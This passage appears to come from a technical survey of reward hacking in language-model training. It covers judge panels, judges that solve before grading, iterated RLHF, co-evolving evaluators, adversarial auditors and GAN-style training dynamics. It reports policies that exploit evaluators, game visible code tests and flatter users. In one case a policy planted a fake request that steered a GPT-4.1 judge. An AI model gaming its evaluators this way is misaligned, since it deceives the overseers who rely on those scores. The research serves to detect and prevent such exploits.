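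In Zhou's experiment, both correlation and training weakened the panel. Before training, the panel would have passed 24% of wrong answers if the three judges had erred independently. It passed 44%, so correlation added 20 points. After training, the expected rate was 47% and the actual rate was 55%, a gap of 8 points. By then, the panel passed wrong answers mostly because each judge had become easy to fool on its own.

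### A stack of evaluators is still one reward function

A developer can combine many judges, filters and monitors, but training turns their outputs into one number for each response, so the combination is a single reward function. If its parts are frozen, it is a fixed evaluator, and strong optimisation will push the policy towards whatever it overrates.

Zhou proves a version of this for panels that vote. The proof assumes that every judge is more likely to pass more plausible answers. It covers any voting rule in which an extra vote to pass never counts against an answer, including majority and unanimity rules. When an answer is so plausible that every judge is almost certain to pass it, the panel is almost certain to pass it too, whether or not it's right.

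Checking for disagreement among judges doesn't reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each judge's score as the response's quality plus an error. If the quality rises by some amount and every judge's error falls by the same amount, the scores don't change. Distinguishing a good response from one that every judge overrates equally therefore requires outside labels. For the same reason, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which checks its policies with three frontier judges that must all agree, treats the panel as a stronger reference and not as ground truth.

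Defenders of panels can accept all this and still reply that a reward function doesn't have to be perfect. It has to be harder to exploit than to satisfy honestly, and judges with independent errors make exploitation harder. Afrin and Shihab's results allow a rough estimate of how much. When J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error variance as much as this many independent judges would:

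effective judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

They also bound how far the winning score can exceed true quality when a policy picks the best of K responses. If v is the variance of the panel's average error, the expected excess is at most √(2v log K), leaving aside any error that is the same for every response to the prompt. Dividing v by three therefore allows log K to triple before the bound returns to the same level. The table takes one judge and 100 responses as the starting point and uses Kohli's 0.39 for correlated judges:

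| Panel | Effective judges | Responses searched to reach the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 100 |
| Three judges, ρ = 0 | 3 | 1,000,000 |
| Three judges, ρ = 0.39 | 1.7 | about 2,300 |
| Nine judges, ρ = 0.39 | 2.2 | about 23,000 |
| Unlimited judges, ρ = 0.39 | 2.6 | about 130,000 |

Three independent judges would withstand more searching than any number of correlated ones, but a correlated panel still improves on one judge. In Afrin and Shihab's test, five judges each chose among 32 answers to mathematics problems. Averaging their scores selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average, and reduced the overestimate of quality. The model writing the answers got only 3% of them right, so there was little to gain.

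The table describes blind search, but reinforcement learning is guided by reward. The three independent judges from earlier each pass 20% of wrong answers, so a wrong answer gets past all three 0.8% of the time. If each judge also has one quirk that guarantees a pass, a policy that finds the first quirk raises the panel's pass rate for its wrong answers to 4%. Finding the second raises it to 20%, and finding the third raises it to 100%. Each discovery earns more reward, so the policy can learn the exploits one at a time instead of having to find all three at once. Independence still helps, because the policy has to learn three exploits, while a shared weakness would require only one. Whether that's enough depends on how hard it is to get the answers right. This was very hard for Zhou's policy, which had to answer without working anything out.

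### Making the judge answer first

Adding more judges of the same kind helps little if they all respond to plausibility. Zhou looked for a check that doesn't depend on plausibility. When told to recompute the solution and reject the answer if uncertain, the Qwen3-4B judge still passed 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. The rate fell to 1.2% when Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which it could still see. That is about one wrong answer in a sample of 128 problems, but a version that hid the policy's answer did as well on the full test set and passed 97% of right answers.

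This works because a wrong answer can no longer pass by looking right. If the judge truly works independently and accepts only an exact match, a wrong answer passes only when the judge makes the same mistake:

share of wrong answers passed ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems

The judge solved 93% of the problems, so the ceiling is about 7%. The judge that was only told to recompute passed ten times as many, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its supposed recalculation.

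Zhou also used the hidden-answer version as the training reward. It passed none of about 380 wrong answers during training, but the policy's accuracy didn't improve.

The better the judge, the lower the ceiling. A judge that solves 30% of the problems could pass up to 70% of wrong answers, and where it reliably makes one particular mistake, the policy learns that mistake from the reward. Such a judge would also withhold reward for right answers it can't find itself, which makes it a poor guide for a more capable policy. Zhou's set-up was the opposite, with a judge that could reason and a policy that couldn't.

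Zhou tested weaker judges on programming by having them select from 16 programs written by Qwen3-1.7B, then comparing their verdicts on the selected programs with the results of hidden tests. When the 1.7B model judged its own programs, the pass rate it reported exceeded the true one by 59 percentage points. Having it write its own solution before judging increased the gap to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. For an 8B judge, the same change reduced the gap from 38 points to 23, which is still large.

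Many tasks also have no single correct answer to compare against. Two good essays on the same question may have almost no sentences in common, so a judge that has written its own essay still has to decide whether the essay it is grading is good.

A further risk of leaving the policy's response in view is that a policy could learn to influence the judge's own answer. No policy had that chance in Zhou's experiments, because Zhou tested this version on answers from a policy trained against an ordinary judge, and hid the answers whenever a judge that solves first supplied the reward. The second Llama policy from Liu and colleagues shows how this might happen. Arena-Hard's instructions for hard prompts tell the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. One user had asked for a script that saves a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy supplied a script, followed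 by a fake version of the request that demanded two particular headings, that exact script and the closing word "done". GPT-4.1 wrote its own answer first, but that answer reproduced the policy's script and the headings. It then marked the competing response down for not ending in "done".

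## Retraining the evaluator as the model changes

A panel of judges, or a judge that writes its own answer before grading, is still a fixed evaluator, and further training can still lead the policy to exploit its errors. Developers can instead wait for an exploit to appear, label some examples of it and retrain the evaluator to give them low scores. Repeating this process with preference labels is called iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and it is common in industry. It is less clear whether retraining eliminates reward hacking or only replaces one exploit with another.

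### The retraining loop

One round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes responses to a set of prompts, usually two for each.
2. A labeller marks the better response. The labeller can be a person, a program or a stronger model.
3. Developers train the evaluator on the new labels, with or without labels from earlier rounds.
4. They optimise the policy against the retrained evaluator and go back to the first step.

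The responses have to come from the current policy because an exploit is hard to label before the policy uses it. The starting policy in Lyu and colleagues' study wrote an empty answer about once in 9,200 responses. A round of 1,000 comparisons covers 2,000 responses, so about 80% of the time it would contain no empty answers. Once training has made the exploit common, the same number of comparisons will include hundreds of examples.

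Developers can also wait too long to retrain the evaluator. A comparison directly shows that an exploit is worse than an ordinary response only if exactly one of the two responses uses it. If a share f of responses use the exploit, 2f(1 − f) of random pairs meet this condition. Out of 1,000 pairs, about 500 do when half the responses use the exploit, about 20 when 99% do, and none when all do. Pairing new responses with older ones would avoid this shortage.

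### Four rounds with very small models

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the loop four times under controlled conditions in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. As in the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, a large reward model, the gold evaluator, stood in for human labellers. It had 7 billion parameters. The policy, the open model Pythia-410M, had 410 million, and the evaluators it was trained against had only 70 or 160 million. The policies in Liu and colleagues' refusal experiment were 10 to 20 times as large as Pythia-410M.

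In each round, the gold evaluator compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues varied three parts of the loop:

| Choice | Options | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the evaluator | latest round only; all rounds pooled; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | pooling everything |
| Reward for the policy | latest reward model; mean or lowest score from all of them; one model with their averaged weights | little difference with 70M evaluators |
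| Starting point for the policy | original policy; last round's policy; a blend of the two | original policy |

Retraining the evaluator improved results under all three ways of choosing the data. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. In the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at similar distances, provided the policy restarted from the original model.

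Pooling gave the evaluator more data, with 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round instead of 1,000. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models stayed near chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons, so the first-round evaluator may have had too few. But evaluators trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round evaluator, which had the same number. That part of the gain must come from which responses the gold evaluator labelled.

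Whichever options Wolf and colleagues chose, the gains became small after three rounds, and some reward hacking remained after four. They also compared the full distribution of each evaluator's scores with the gold evaluator's, since averages can hide errors among the highest scores. In every round, the mismatch grew again once the policy had changed enough. So each retrained evaluator, like a fixed one, was most reliable on responses close to those in its training data.

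Restarting each round from the original policy was the safest choice. The new policy revisits behaviors in which an earlier policy found exploits, but the evaluator has now been trained on labeled examples of those exploits. However, each restart discards what the previous policy learned.

Policies that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering. In one set of runs, the policy exploited its evaluator again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy: the policy's responses had become too alike. Reinforcement learning can only make a response more likely if the policy sometimes produces it, so even an accurate evaluator has little to reward when nearly every response uses the same exploit. Blending the old and new policies' weights gave steady gains on average, but the worst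 runs still didn't recover.

The small scale limits how far these results apply to current systems. Wolf and colleagues defend it by noting that policy size didn't change the shape of the 2022 curves, but a policy's ability to recover from an exploit may well depend on its size. The combined reward models already did better with 160-million-parameter evaluators than with 70-million-parameter ones, nearly matching pooled data by the fourth round. The gold evaluator also supplied both the labels and the final scores, so any exploit that fooled it would have counted as an improvement.

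### Evaluators that learn during training

More recent systems update the evaluator as part of policy training. They include *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and DynamicRubric. They differ widely in where their labels come from, and some papers test the value of updating the evaluator more directly than others.

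| System | What changes during training | Source of new labels | Closest test of updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | a reward model, at every step | a program that checks answers against a key | the same reward model, frozen |
| ARCO | a model that writes and applies criteria for each action, on every batch | whether the final answer matches the known one | other methods with frozen evaluators |
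| DynamicRubric | a model that writes criteria, in every round | a public set of ranked responses | training on old or current responses |
| EvoRS | criteria, scoring rules and how scores combine, as often as every five steps | a language model that looks for faults | the final reward system, used from the start |

In Cooper, Hong and colleagues train models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The reward model takes the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and estimates whether the response is right. At each step, they update the reward model on pairs of right and wrong responses. A program identifies the right responses by comparing their final answers with the answer key.

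The program is reliable when it accepts a response but not when it rejects one. In a test, 96% of the responses it accepted were right, but so were 28% of those it rejected, often because they gave the answer in an unexpected format. This may be why Hong and colleagues don't use rejected responses as their wrong examples. Instead, they have a language model rewrite an accepted response to reach a wrong answer, then use the program to check that the new answer is wrong.

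They compared four conditions, measuring average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Reward model, frozen | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Program alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model, updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The frozen reward model was exploited badly even though it had access to the correct answer. After about 120 steps, the Qwen policy's rewards jumped to nearly 1.0 and its accuracy collapsed. When the reward model was updated during training, rewards stayed around 0.5. The updates hardly changed the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark of ordinary responses, which began at 89.4% and stayed at about 89.7% throughout training, so they must have corrected errors that the benchmark didn't test for.

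Using the program's verdicts directly as the reward worked almost as well as Cooper, so the learned evaluator added only half a point. Most of Cooper's advantage over the frozen reward model was available from the answer key alone.

ARCO also relies on known answers, but it uses them to score individual actions. Its policy answers questions by searching for several passages in turn. For each action, a second model writes three criteria and gives a score between −1 and 1. Tian and colleagues train this second model so that the scores for one attempt add up to the result R, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one:

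loss = (sum of the action scores − R)²

Suppose three actions score 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total of 0.8. The loss is 0.04 if the answer was right and 0.64 if it was wrong. If the policy learns to make searches that look sensible but lead to wrong answers, the evaluator's next update lowers their scores. But the label for a single attempt constrains only the total. Scores of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 fit a correct answer as well as 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 do, and only a comparison of many attempts can show which action deserved credit.

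ARCO had the highest accuracy on all three question sets with both models tested, beating the runner-up by 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points, or 4 to 14 questions out of 500. The alternatives with frozen evaluators also differed from ARCO in other ways, which makes it hard to say how much updating the evaluator contributed. Evaluator size seemed to matter little. On one question set, a 0.6-billion-parameter evaluator did as well as a 4-billion one.

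### Does the evaluator need current responses?

Cooper's frozen reward model received neither further training nor examples from the current policy. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* reports a test that separates these two factors. After one round, the researchers had an improved policy and an evaluator trained on the starting policy's responses. They then trained the evaluator further on responses from either the improved policy or the starting policy. The improved policy's responses led to larger gains on preference benchmarks, while more training on the starting policy's responses sometimes made the evaluator worse.

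They also continued training the improved policy, once against the old evaluator and once against the updated one. The updated evaluator produced larger gains on all four benchmarks of open-ended tasks. This comparison is less clean, because the updated evaluator had also had an extra round of training. Language-model judges scored the open-ended tasks, so an exploit that worked on both the evaluator and the judges could have raised the results. Policies trained with DynamicRubric also improved on mathematics, science and programming tasks with checkable answers, which is some reassurance.

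EvoRS tests in a different way whether the evaluator must keep changing. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for creative writing and role-play. At regular intervals, a language-model agent called the designer reads recent responses and their rewards, looks for a fault in the reward system and proposes several repairs. It can change both the criteria and how the system scores responses. For example, a new criterion against unsupported statistics might barely lower the total score of a response full of them, whereas a separate penalty would lower it more. EvoRS rescores the same responses under each proposal and adopts the one that best fixes the fault without disrupting rewards that were working. If none helps, the reward system stays as it is.

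| Reward system | Writing score | Role-play score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed criteria | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Final EvoRS system, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

In role-play, EvoRS improved the policy by using a sequence of reward systems, each suited to the policy at the time. Using only the final system from the start produced none of that gain and left the policy slightly worse than before training. This suggests that EvoRS did not work only by arriving at a better reward system.

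These scores are averages from three language-model judges, and neither task has a ground truth. Li and colleagues also checked responses for known reward-hacking patterns, without knowing which method had produced each response. On the writing task, they found these patterns in 6.5% of EvoRS responses, compared with 13.8% under fixed criteria and 7.7% before training. They had fixed the list of patterns in advance, so the check could miss a new kind of exploit.

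Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, collected similar comparisons from many papers that tested the same model with a frozen counterpart and with one that kept changing. The counterparts included opponents and training tasks as well as evaluators. The changing counterpart gave better results in most settings, but the gains shrank as training went on, much like the plateau in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues.

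This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Researchers who run such a comparison have usually designed the changing version themselves, and are more likely to publish if it wins. For their chart of progress over time, Zong and colleagues also left out runs that never improved, and they plotted each remaining run as a fraction of its own best gain:

(score − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

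A run that gained half a point and one that gained 20 points both reach 1 on this scale. The chart can show when gains tend to occur, but not how large or common they are.

### Searching for outputs that the evaluator overrates

In the ordinary retraining loop, people label examples of an exploit only after the policy has started using it. Developers can look for exploits earlier by training a separate model to produce responses that the evaluator overrates. The hard part is recognising overrated responses without having a person check every high-scoring one.

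One way to retrain the evaluator is to search for responses on which reward models disagree and add them to the training data, as *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) does. If one reward model gives a response 9 and another gives it 2, the 9 is suspect. But if both give a bad response 9, there is no disagreement for the search to find.

Bukharin and colleagues tested the resulting policies on 128 held-out prompts, using two large language models as judges and a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model. The policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF, but their best scores were only slightly higher. The main benefit was that reward hacking set in later. Another method, which adds randomly chosen responses to the training data, also did well but was less stable, which suggests that the search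 itself helped.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead freeze a reward model and train two other models around it. A "hacker" earns reward for responses that score highly and escape detection. An "auditor", a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations, estimates the probability that a response is genuine. Its training examples of genuine responses are preferred responses from the original human comparisons, checked against task-specific measures.

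Not every high-scoring response from the hacker is an exploit, so Beigi and colleagues filter them with a suspicion score:

S = (1 − C) × G

G is how far the hacker's response outscores the human-preferred one, divided by how far the preferred one outscores the rejected one. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected response to the hacker's matches the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one in the reward model's activations. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 3 and the hacker's 7, G is (7 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 2. Suspicion is then only 0.2 if the directions match closely (C = 0.9), but 1.8 if they hardly match (C = 0.1). The auditor trains on the most suspicious responses, including old ones it still gets wrong, so that it doesn't forget earlier exploits.

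In the final stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the auditor and train a new policy on the reward model's score multiplied by A^γ, where A is the auditor's probability that the response is genuine and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In a test on responses with similarly high rewards, A averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, those averages would leave a genuine response with 79% of its reward and an exploit with 4%.

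Their results for Llama-3.1-8B include a direct test of retraining, because in one condition they retrained the reward model on the hacker's responses and didn't use the auditor:

| Training method | Gives in when a user disputes a correct answer | Games the visible programming tests | Passes held-out programming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% | 37.1% |
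| Retrained on disagreements (Bukharin and colleagues' method) | 47.6% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor reduces the reward | 36.4% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The two kinds of retraining reduced the exploits by between 30% and 43%, and the auditor reduced them further. Programming improved much less, as measured by the held-out tests, which are the clearest ground truth here. The pass rate was 1.3 points higher for the policy trained with the auditor than for the one trained on the ordinary reward model, and neither kind of retraining changed it much.

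Beigi and colleagues argue that a policy can eventually learn to exploit a retrained reward model, while the auditor keeps checking throughout training. But the auditor is also frozen by then, so a longer or stronger training run could still learn to evade it. They expect it to keep working because it was trained against a hacker model that tried to evade it, which is plausible for exploits like the hacker's. It detects some other kinds of exploit better than others. Auditors trained on either responses that give in to users or needlessly long answers scored 0.75 to 0.77 at detecting the other kind, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores were only 0.55 to 0.62 when either the training or the test, but not both, involved gaming code.

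### A retrained evaluator copies its labels

All these methods depend on something that identifies an overrated response. Suppose a labeller approves a certain kind of response with probability p, and the evaluator predicts approval with probability q. The standard training loss is, on average:

loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Suppose the labeller approves a given kind of response with probability p, and the evaluator approves it with probability q. The evaluator's expected cross-entropy loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at q = p. Given enough examples, retraining therefore makes a sufficiently flexible evaluator approve each kind of response as often as the labeller does, whether or not the labeller is right.

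Take the mathematics judge from the first section, which passed 95% of wrong answers that ended with a confident "verification". What retraining does to that figure depends entirely on who labels those answers:

| Source of labels | Wrong answers labelled as right | Pass rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 0% |
| Another language model that likes the same style | 85% | 85% |
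| The judge's own probabilities | 95% | 95% |
| The judge's own verdicts, rounded to yes or no | 100% | 100% |

Retraining the judge on labels from another model with the same weakness barely helps, because the exploit still scores nearly as high as a correct answer. Retraining it on its own probabilities changes nothing, and retraining it on its own rounded verdicts turns a strong bias into a complete one. When the judge's labels come from its own outputs, the policy can keep producing the mistake and the judge can keep rewarding it indefinitely, and more rounds of retraining won't reveal it.

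A few good labels can also have little effect when mixed with many poor ones. If the answer key labels 10% of the exploit answers and the similar language model labels the rest, the retrained judge passes 0.9 × 85% = 76.5% of those answers. With half the labels from the key, it still passes 42.5%. Developers can do better by giving the reliable labels more weight or by using them for the highest-scoring responses.

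One result seems to count against this argument. DynamicRubric tested an evaluator trained without any ranked responses. Its only reward was for criteria that some responses pass and others fail, which carries no information about which responses are better. It still averaged 56.9% on six preference benchmarks, compared with 58.1% for the full method and 52.7% for an evaluator trained only on the ranked responses.

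The starting model probably already had some knowledge of which responses were better. Before training, it chose the better of two responses on one benchmark only 36% of the time. That is worse than guessing, so it was probably giving many pairs equal scores, which the benchmark doesn't count as correct. Criteria that separate the responses break those ties, and the model could usually order them correctly using what it already knew. The ablation also tested evaluators on existing responses, without a policy being optimized against them. It shows that a capable model can become a better evaluator without new labels, but not that it would correct a mistaken belief about what makes a response good.

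EvoRS can make corrections without an answer key for a similar reason. Its designer, a separate language model, diagnoses faults in the responses, and these diagnoses replace outside labels. They can fix faults that the designer detects, but if the designer also judges a bad response to be good, it has no basis for proposing a repair.

Even accurate labels can fail to reveal an exploit if none of the labeled responses contain it. DynamicRubric's ranked data contain seven responses to each prompt, none written by the policy being trained. The evaluator writes criteria after reading the policy's current responses, and earns reward if those criteria rank the seven correctly. The criteria could rank all seven correctly and still reward a trick that appears in none of them. In production, the developers refresh the ranked data, which would help if the new responses include the policy's recent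 mistakes.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss failures that come from flaws in the preference data. If the people who compared responses favoured flattery, a flattering response will differ from the rejected response in the same direction as the preferred one does. It will therefore get a low suspicion score, and training will give the auditor little signal that it is an exploit.

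## Training a discriminator and a model together: convergence, cycling and forgetting

Retraining an evaluator helps only if its new labels are right, and good labels are often scarce. A discriminator doesn't have this problem because developers always know whether an output came from the policy or the reference source, so they can update the discriminator on every batch without asking anyone which output is better. But the policy is then training against an evaluator that keeps changing in response to it, and this training doesn't always converge.

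### The adversarial game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced this kind of training for images. A generator turns random noise into a picture. A discriminator estimates the probability D that a picture came from the training data and not from the generator. The discriminator tries to maximise the following quantity, and the generator tries to minimise it:

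average of log D over real pictures + average of log(1 − D) over generated pictures

The best possible discriminator has a simple form. Suppose the reference source produces a certain output with probability p and the generator produces it with probability q. That output contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to the total. The contribution is largest where its slope, p/D − q/(1 − D), is zero, which gives

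D = p / (p + q), and therefore log(D / (1 − D)) = log(p / q)

The ideal score, expressed as log odds, is the log ratio of the two probabilities. If an output makes up 30% of the reference source's outputs and 10% of the generator's, its D is 0.75 and its score is log 3, or about 1.1. In a Meta study, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove that a discriminator trained on pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula has the same ideal score, apart from a constant for each prompt.

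This score is positive for outputs that the reference source produces more often than the policy does, and negative for outputs that the policy overproduces. It therefore changes whenever the policy changes. Suppose a teacher model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and a student learns to imitate it:

| How often the student gives A | A's ideal score minus B's |
|---|---|
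| 20% | 2.77 |
| 50% | 1.39 |
| 80% | 0 |
| 90% | −0.81 |

An up-to-date discriminator stops favouring A once the student matches the teacher, and favours B if the student gives A more often than the teacher does. A discriminator frozen at the start would keep scoring A 2.77 points higher, so the student would learn to give A every time. A student can exploit even an error-free discriminator once it is frozen. For example, if the teacher's answers are longer than the starting student's, a frozen discriminator can keep rewarding extra length after the student has caught up.

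The game is at equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing alone. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that, for a discriminator and generator of unlimited capacity, this happens only when the generator reproduces the reference distribution exactly and D is ½ everywhere. They also prove that training reaches this equilibrium if the discriminator is optimal before every generator update and training can adjust the generator's probabilities directly. In practice, training adjusts network weights instead, and usually updates the discriminator only about once per generator update.

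### What a limited discriminator can miss

Real discriminators also have limited capacity. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) prove in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that this lets a generator fool the discriminator while covering only a small part of the target distribution. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a discriminator with p parameters can't distinguish the target from some distribution with only about p/ε² different outputs, where ε is the largest difference in average score that counts as negligible.

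A simplified version of the proof shows why. Draw m outputs at random from the target, and let the generator produce only those, all equally often. For any one discriminator with scores between 0 and 1, the chance that its average score on these m outputs differs from its average on the whole target by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). If a discriminator has p on-off settings, there are 2^p possible versions of it. The chance that at least one version notices a difference is then at most

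2^p × 2e^(−2mε²)

Once this falls below 1, some set of m outputs must fool every version of the discriminator. With a million settings and an ε of 0.1, about 35 million outputs are enough. The target may be far larger, since pictures that vary in only 100 independent yes-or-no ways can take about 10^30 forms. Training on more examples of the target doesn't help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's capacity.

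The theorem shows that such a generator exists, but not whether training would find it. A follow-up, *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017), tested this by training image generators against discriminators of eight sizes and looking for duplicates among the generated images. With the two smallest discriminators, a batch of 400 images had at least a 50% chance of containing duplicates. If every image were equally likely, the generator could produce at most about 115,000 different ones. Variety grew nearly in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. The researchers describe this as a crude first test.

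Discriminators for language models have billions of parameters, so the theorem allows their students much more variety. But a student can still easily lose rare behaviour. If a particular safety warning appears in 1% of the teacher's responses, dropping it changes the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most 0.01. Chance-level accuracy shows only that the discriminator can't find a difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, likewise notes that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the game captures every aspect of the data.

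### Why two learners can circle

Even when an equilibrium exists, ordinary training may never reach it. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, show this with a game that has one number for each player:

f(x, y) = xy

One player chooses x to make f small, and the other chooses y to make f large. We can think of x as how much longer the student's answers are than the teacher's, and y as the discriminator's penalty for length. The equilibrium is at x = 0 and y = 0. If the answers are too long, the discriminator raises the penalty and the student shortens them. When the lengths match, the penalty is still positive, so the student keeps shortening its answers. The discriminator then starts to reward length, and the answers grow again.

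If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, the new values are

new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx

When we square these and add them, the terms containing xy cancel:

new x² + new y² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.01, or about 1.005. A full circle takes about 63 steps. After 500 steps, the players have circled the equilibrium nearly eight times and are about 12 times as far from it as at the start. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't stop it. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) derives the same growth for a version in which each player controls many numbers.

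The order of the updates makes a large difference. This table gives distances after 500 steps of size 0.1, as multiples of the starting distance:

| How the players update | Final position | Average of all positions |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 12 | 0.22 |
| In turn | about 1 | at most about 0.04 |
| Both at once, looking one step ahead | 0.08 | 0.02 |

When the players take turns, y responds to the new x, and they circle the equilibrium indefinitely at roughly the same distance. Their average position still approaches the equilibrium because overshoots in opposite directions cancel out. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a similar result for a wider class of games: if the steps are small enough, the error of the average shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of steps. When both players move at once, averaging eventually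 fails. After 1,000 steps, the average is about 1.4 times as far from the equilibrium as the starting point, because the later, wider circles outweigh the earlier ones.

In the last row, each player computes where both would be after an ordinary step and uses the gradient at that point. The student in the length example would account for the coming drop in the penalty and cut length by less. This turns the outward spiral into an inward one.

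Neural networks are far more complicated than this game, and the curvature of their loss functions can damp the circling or make it worse. Language-model systems also tend to alternate updates between the two models. In each batch, Chi and colleagues update the student and then the discriminator. This is the second arrangement in the table, even though both models learn throughout training.

### Cycles, forgetting and lopsided contests

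Researchers in competitive coevolution, who evolve populations of programs against each other, studied these problems long before language models. Miconi and Channon recount in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* that Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew hoped for an "arms race" in which each side's progress would create harder tests for the other. One obstacle is that strategy A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, describe how a population can then chase "its own tail", returning to old strategies although every step looks like an improvement. They built simple number games to show this, and distinguished a player's success against its current opponents from its performance on an external measure.

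Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that such games split into two parts. In the transitive part, every player has a rating and the margin of victory is the difference between ratings. In the cyclic part, each player's wins against some opponents cancel its losses to others. Suppose training produces players A, B and C in that order, with ratings 0, 1 and 2. Add a cycle in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each by 3 points:

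| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −4 | +1 | −1 |
| B | +4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| C | −1 | +4 | 0 | +1 |

Each new player beats the one before it by 4 points, yet C, which has the highest rating, loses to A. A fourth player trained only to beat C could do so by copying A. Averaging over all three opponents cancels the cycle and leaves the ratings in the right order, but it works this well only because the pool contains the whole cycle.

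Balduzzi and colleagues' theorem covers symmetric games, where both sides choose from the same set of players. A discriminator and a generator have different roles, so the theorem applies to them only by analogy.

A related problem is forgetting, in which training loses a skill that no current opponent tests. Miconi and Channon evolved simulated creatures for 500 generations to compete for a cube, and plotted the results of contests between champions from different generations. Such a plot shows when a later champion loses to an old opponent that its own ancestor could beat. Sometimes the skill soon returns, but it can also be lost for good.

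A contest can also become so lopsided that neither side learns much from it. In the Elo rating system used for chess, the effect of a small rating gain on a player's chance of winning is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is that chance. This is 0.25 in an even match and about 0.01 when P is 99%, so the training signal is about 25 times weaker in the lopsided match. Balduzzi and colleagues give this as a reason to train against opponents of increasing strength.

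Goodfellow and colleagues met the same problem early in training, when the generator's pictures were so poor that the discriminator easily rejected them. When D is 0.01, log(1 − D) changes at a rate of only 0.01 as the discriminator's log odds rise. They therefore had the generator maximise log D, which changes at a rate of 0.99, and this left the equilibrium the same. They also warned against training the generator too long without updating the discriminator, because the generator may then turn many noise inputs into the same picture.

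### Keeping past opponents

Rosin and Belew addressed cycling and forgetting with a "hall of fame", which keeps strong players from earlier generations as opponents. *Co-evolving Real-Time Strategy Game Micro* (2018) used the hall of fame to evolve combat tactics and describes two more of their methods. The first saves computation by testing each player against only a sample of opponents. The second divides the credit for beating an opponent among all the players that beat it, so a player earns more for defeating an opponent that no other player beat. This keeps unusual skills from disappearing early. In *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011), each network played eight randomly chosen past champions as well as current opponents, so it had to keep its old abilities to score well.

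Balduzzi and colleagues compared ordinary self-play with training against the whole population of past players. One of their two games was Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. Methods that trained against mixtures of past players clearly beat self-play when they entered their whole populations and self-play entered only its final player. When self-play could also enter all its past players, it slightly outperformed two of the three population methods at Blotto, though it remained the worst in the other game. Some of the benefit therefore came from entering a varied population, regardless of what its members had trained against.

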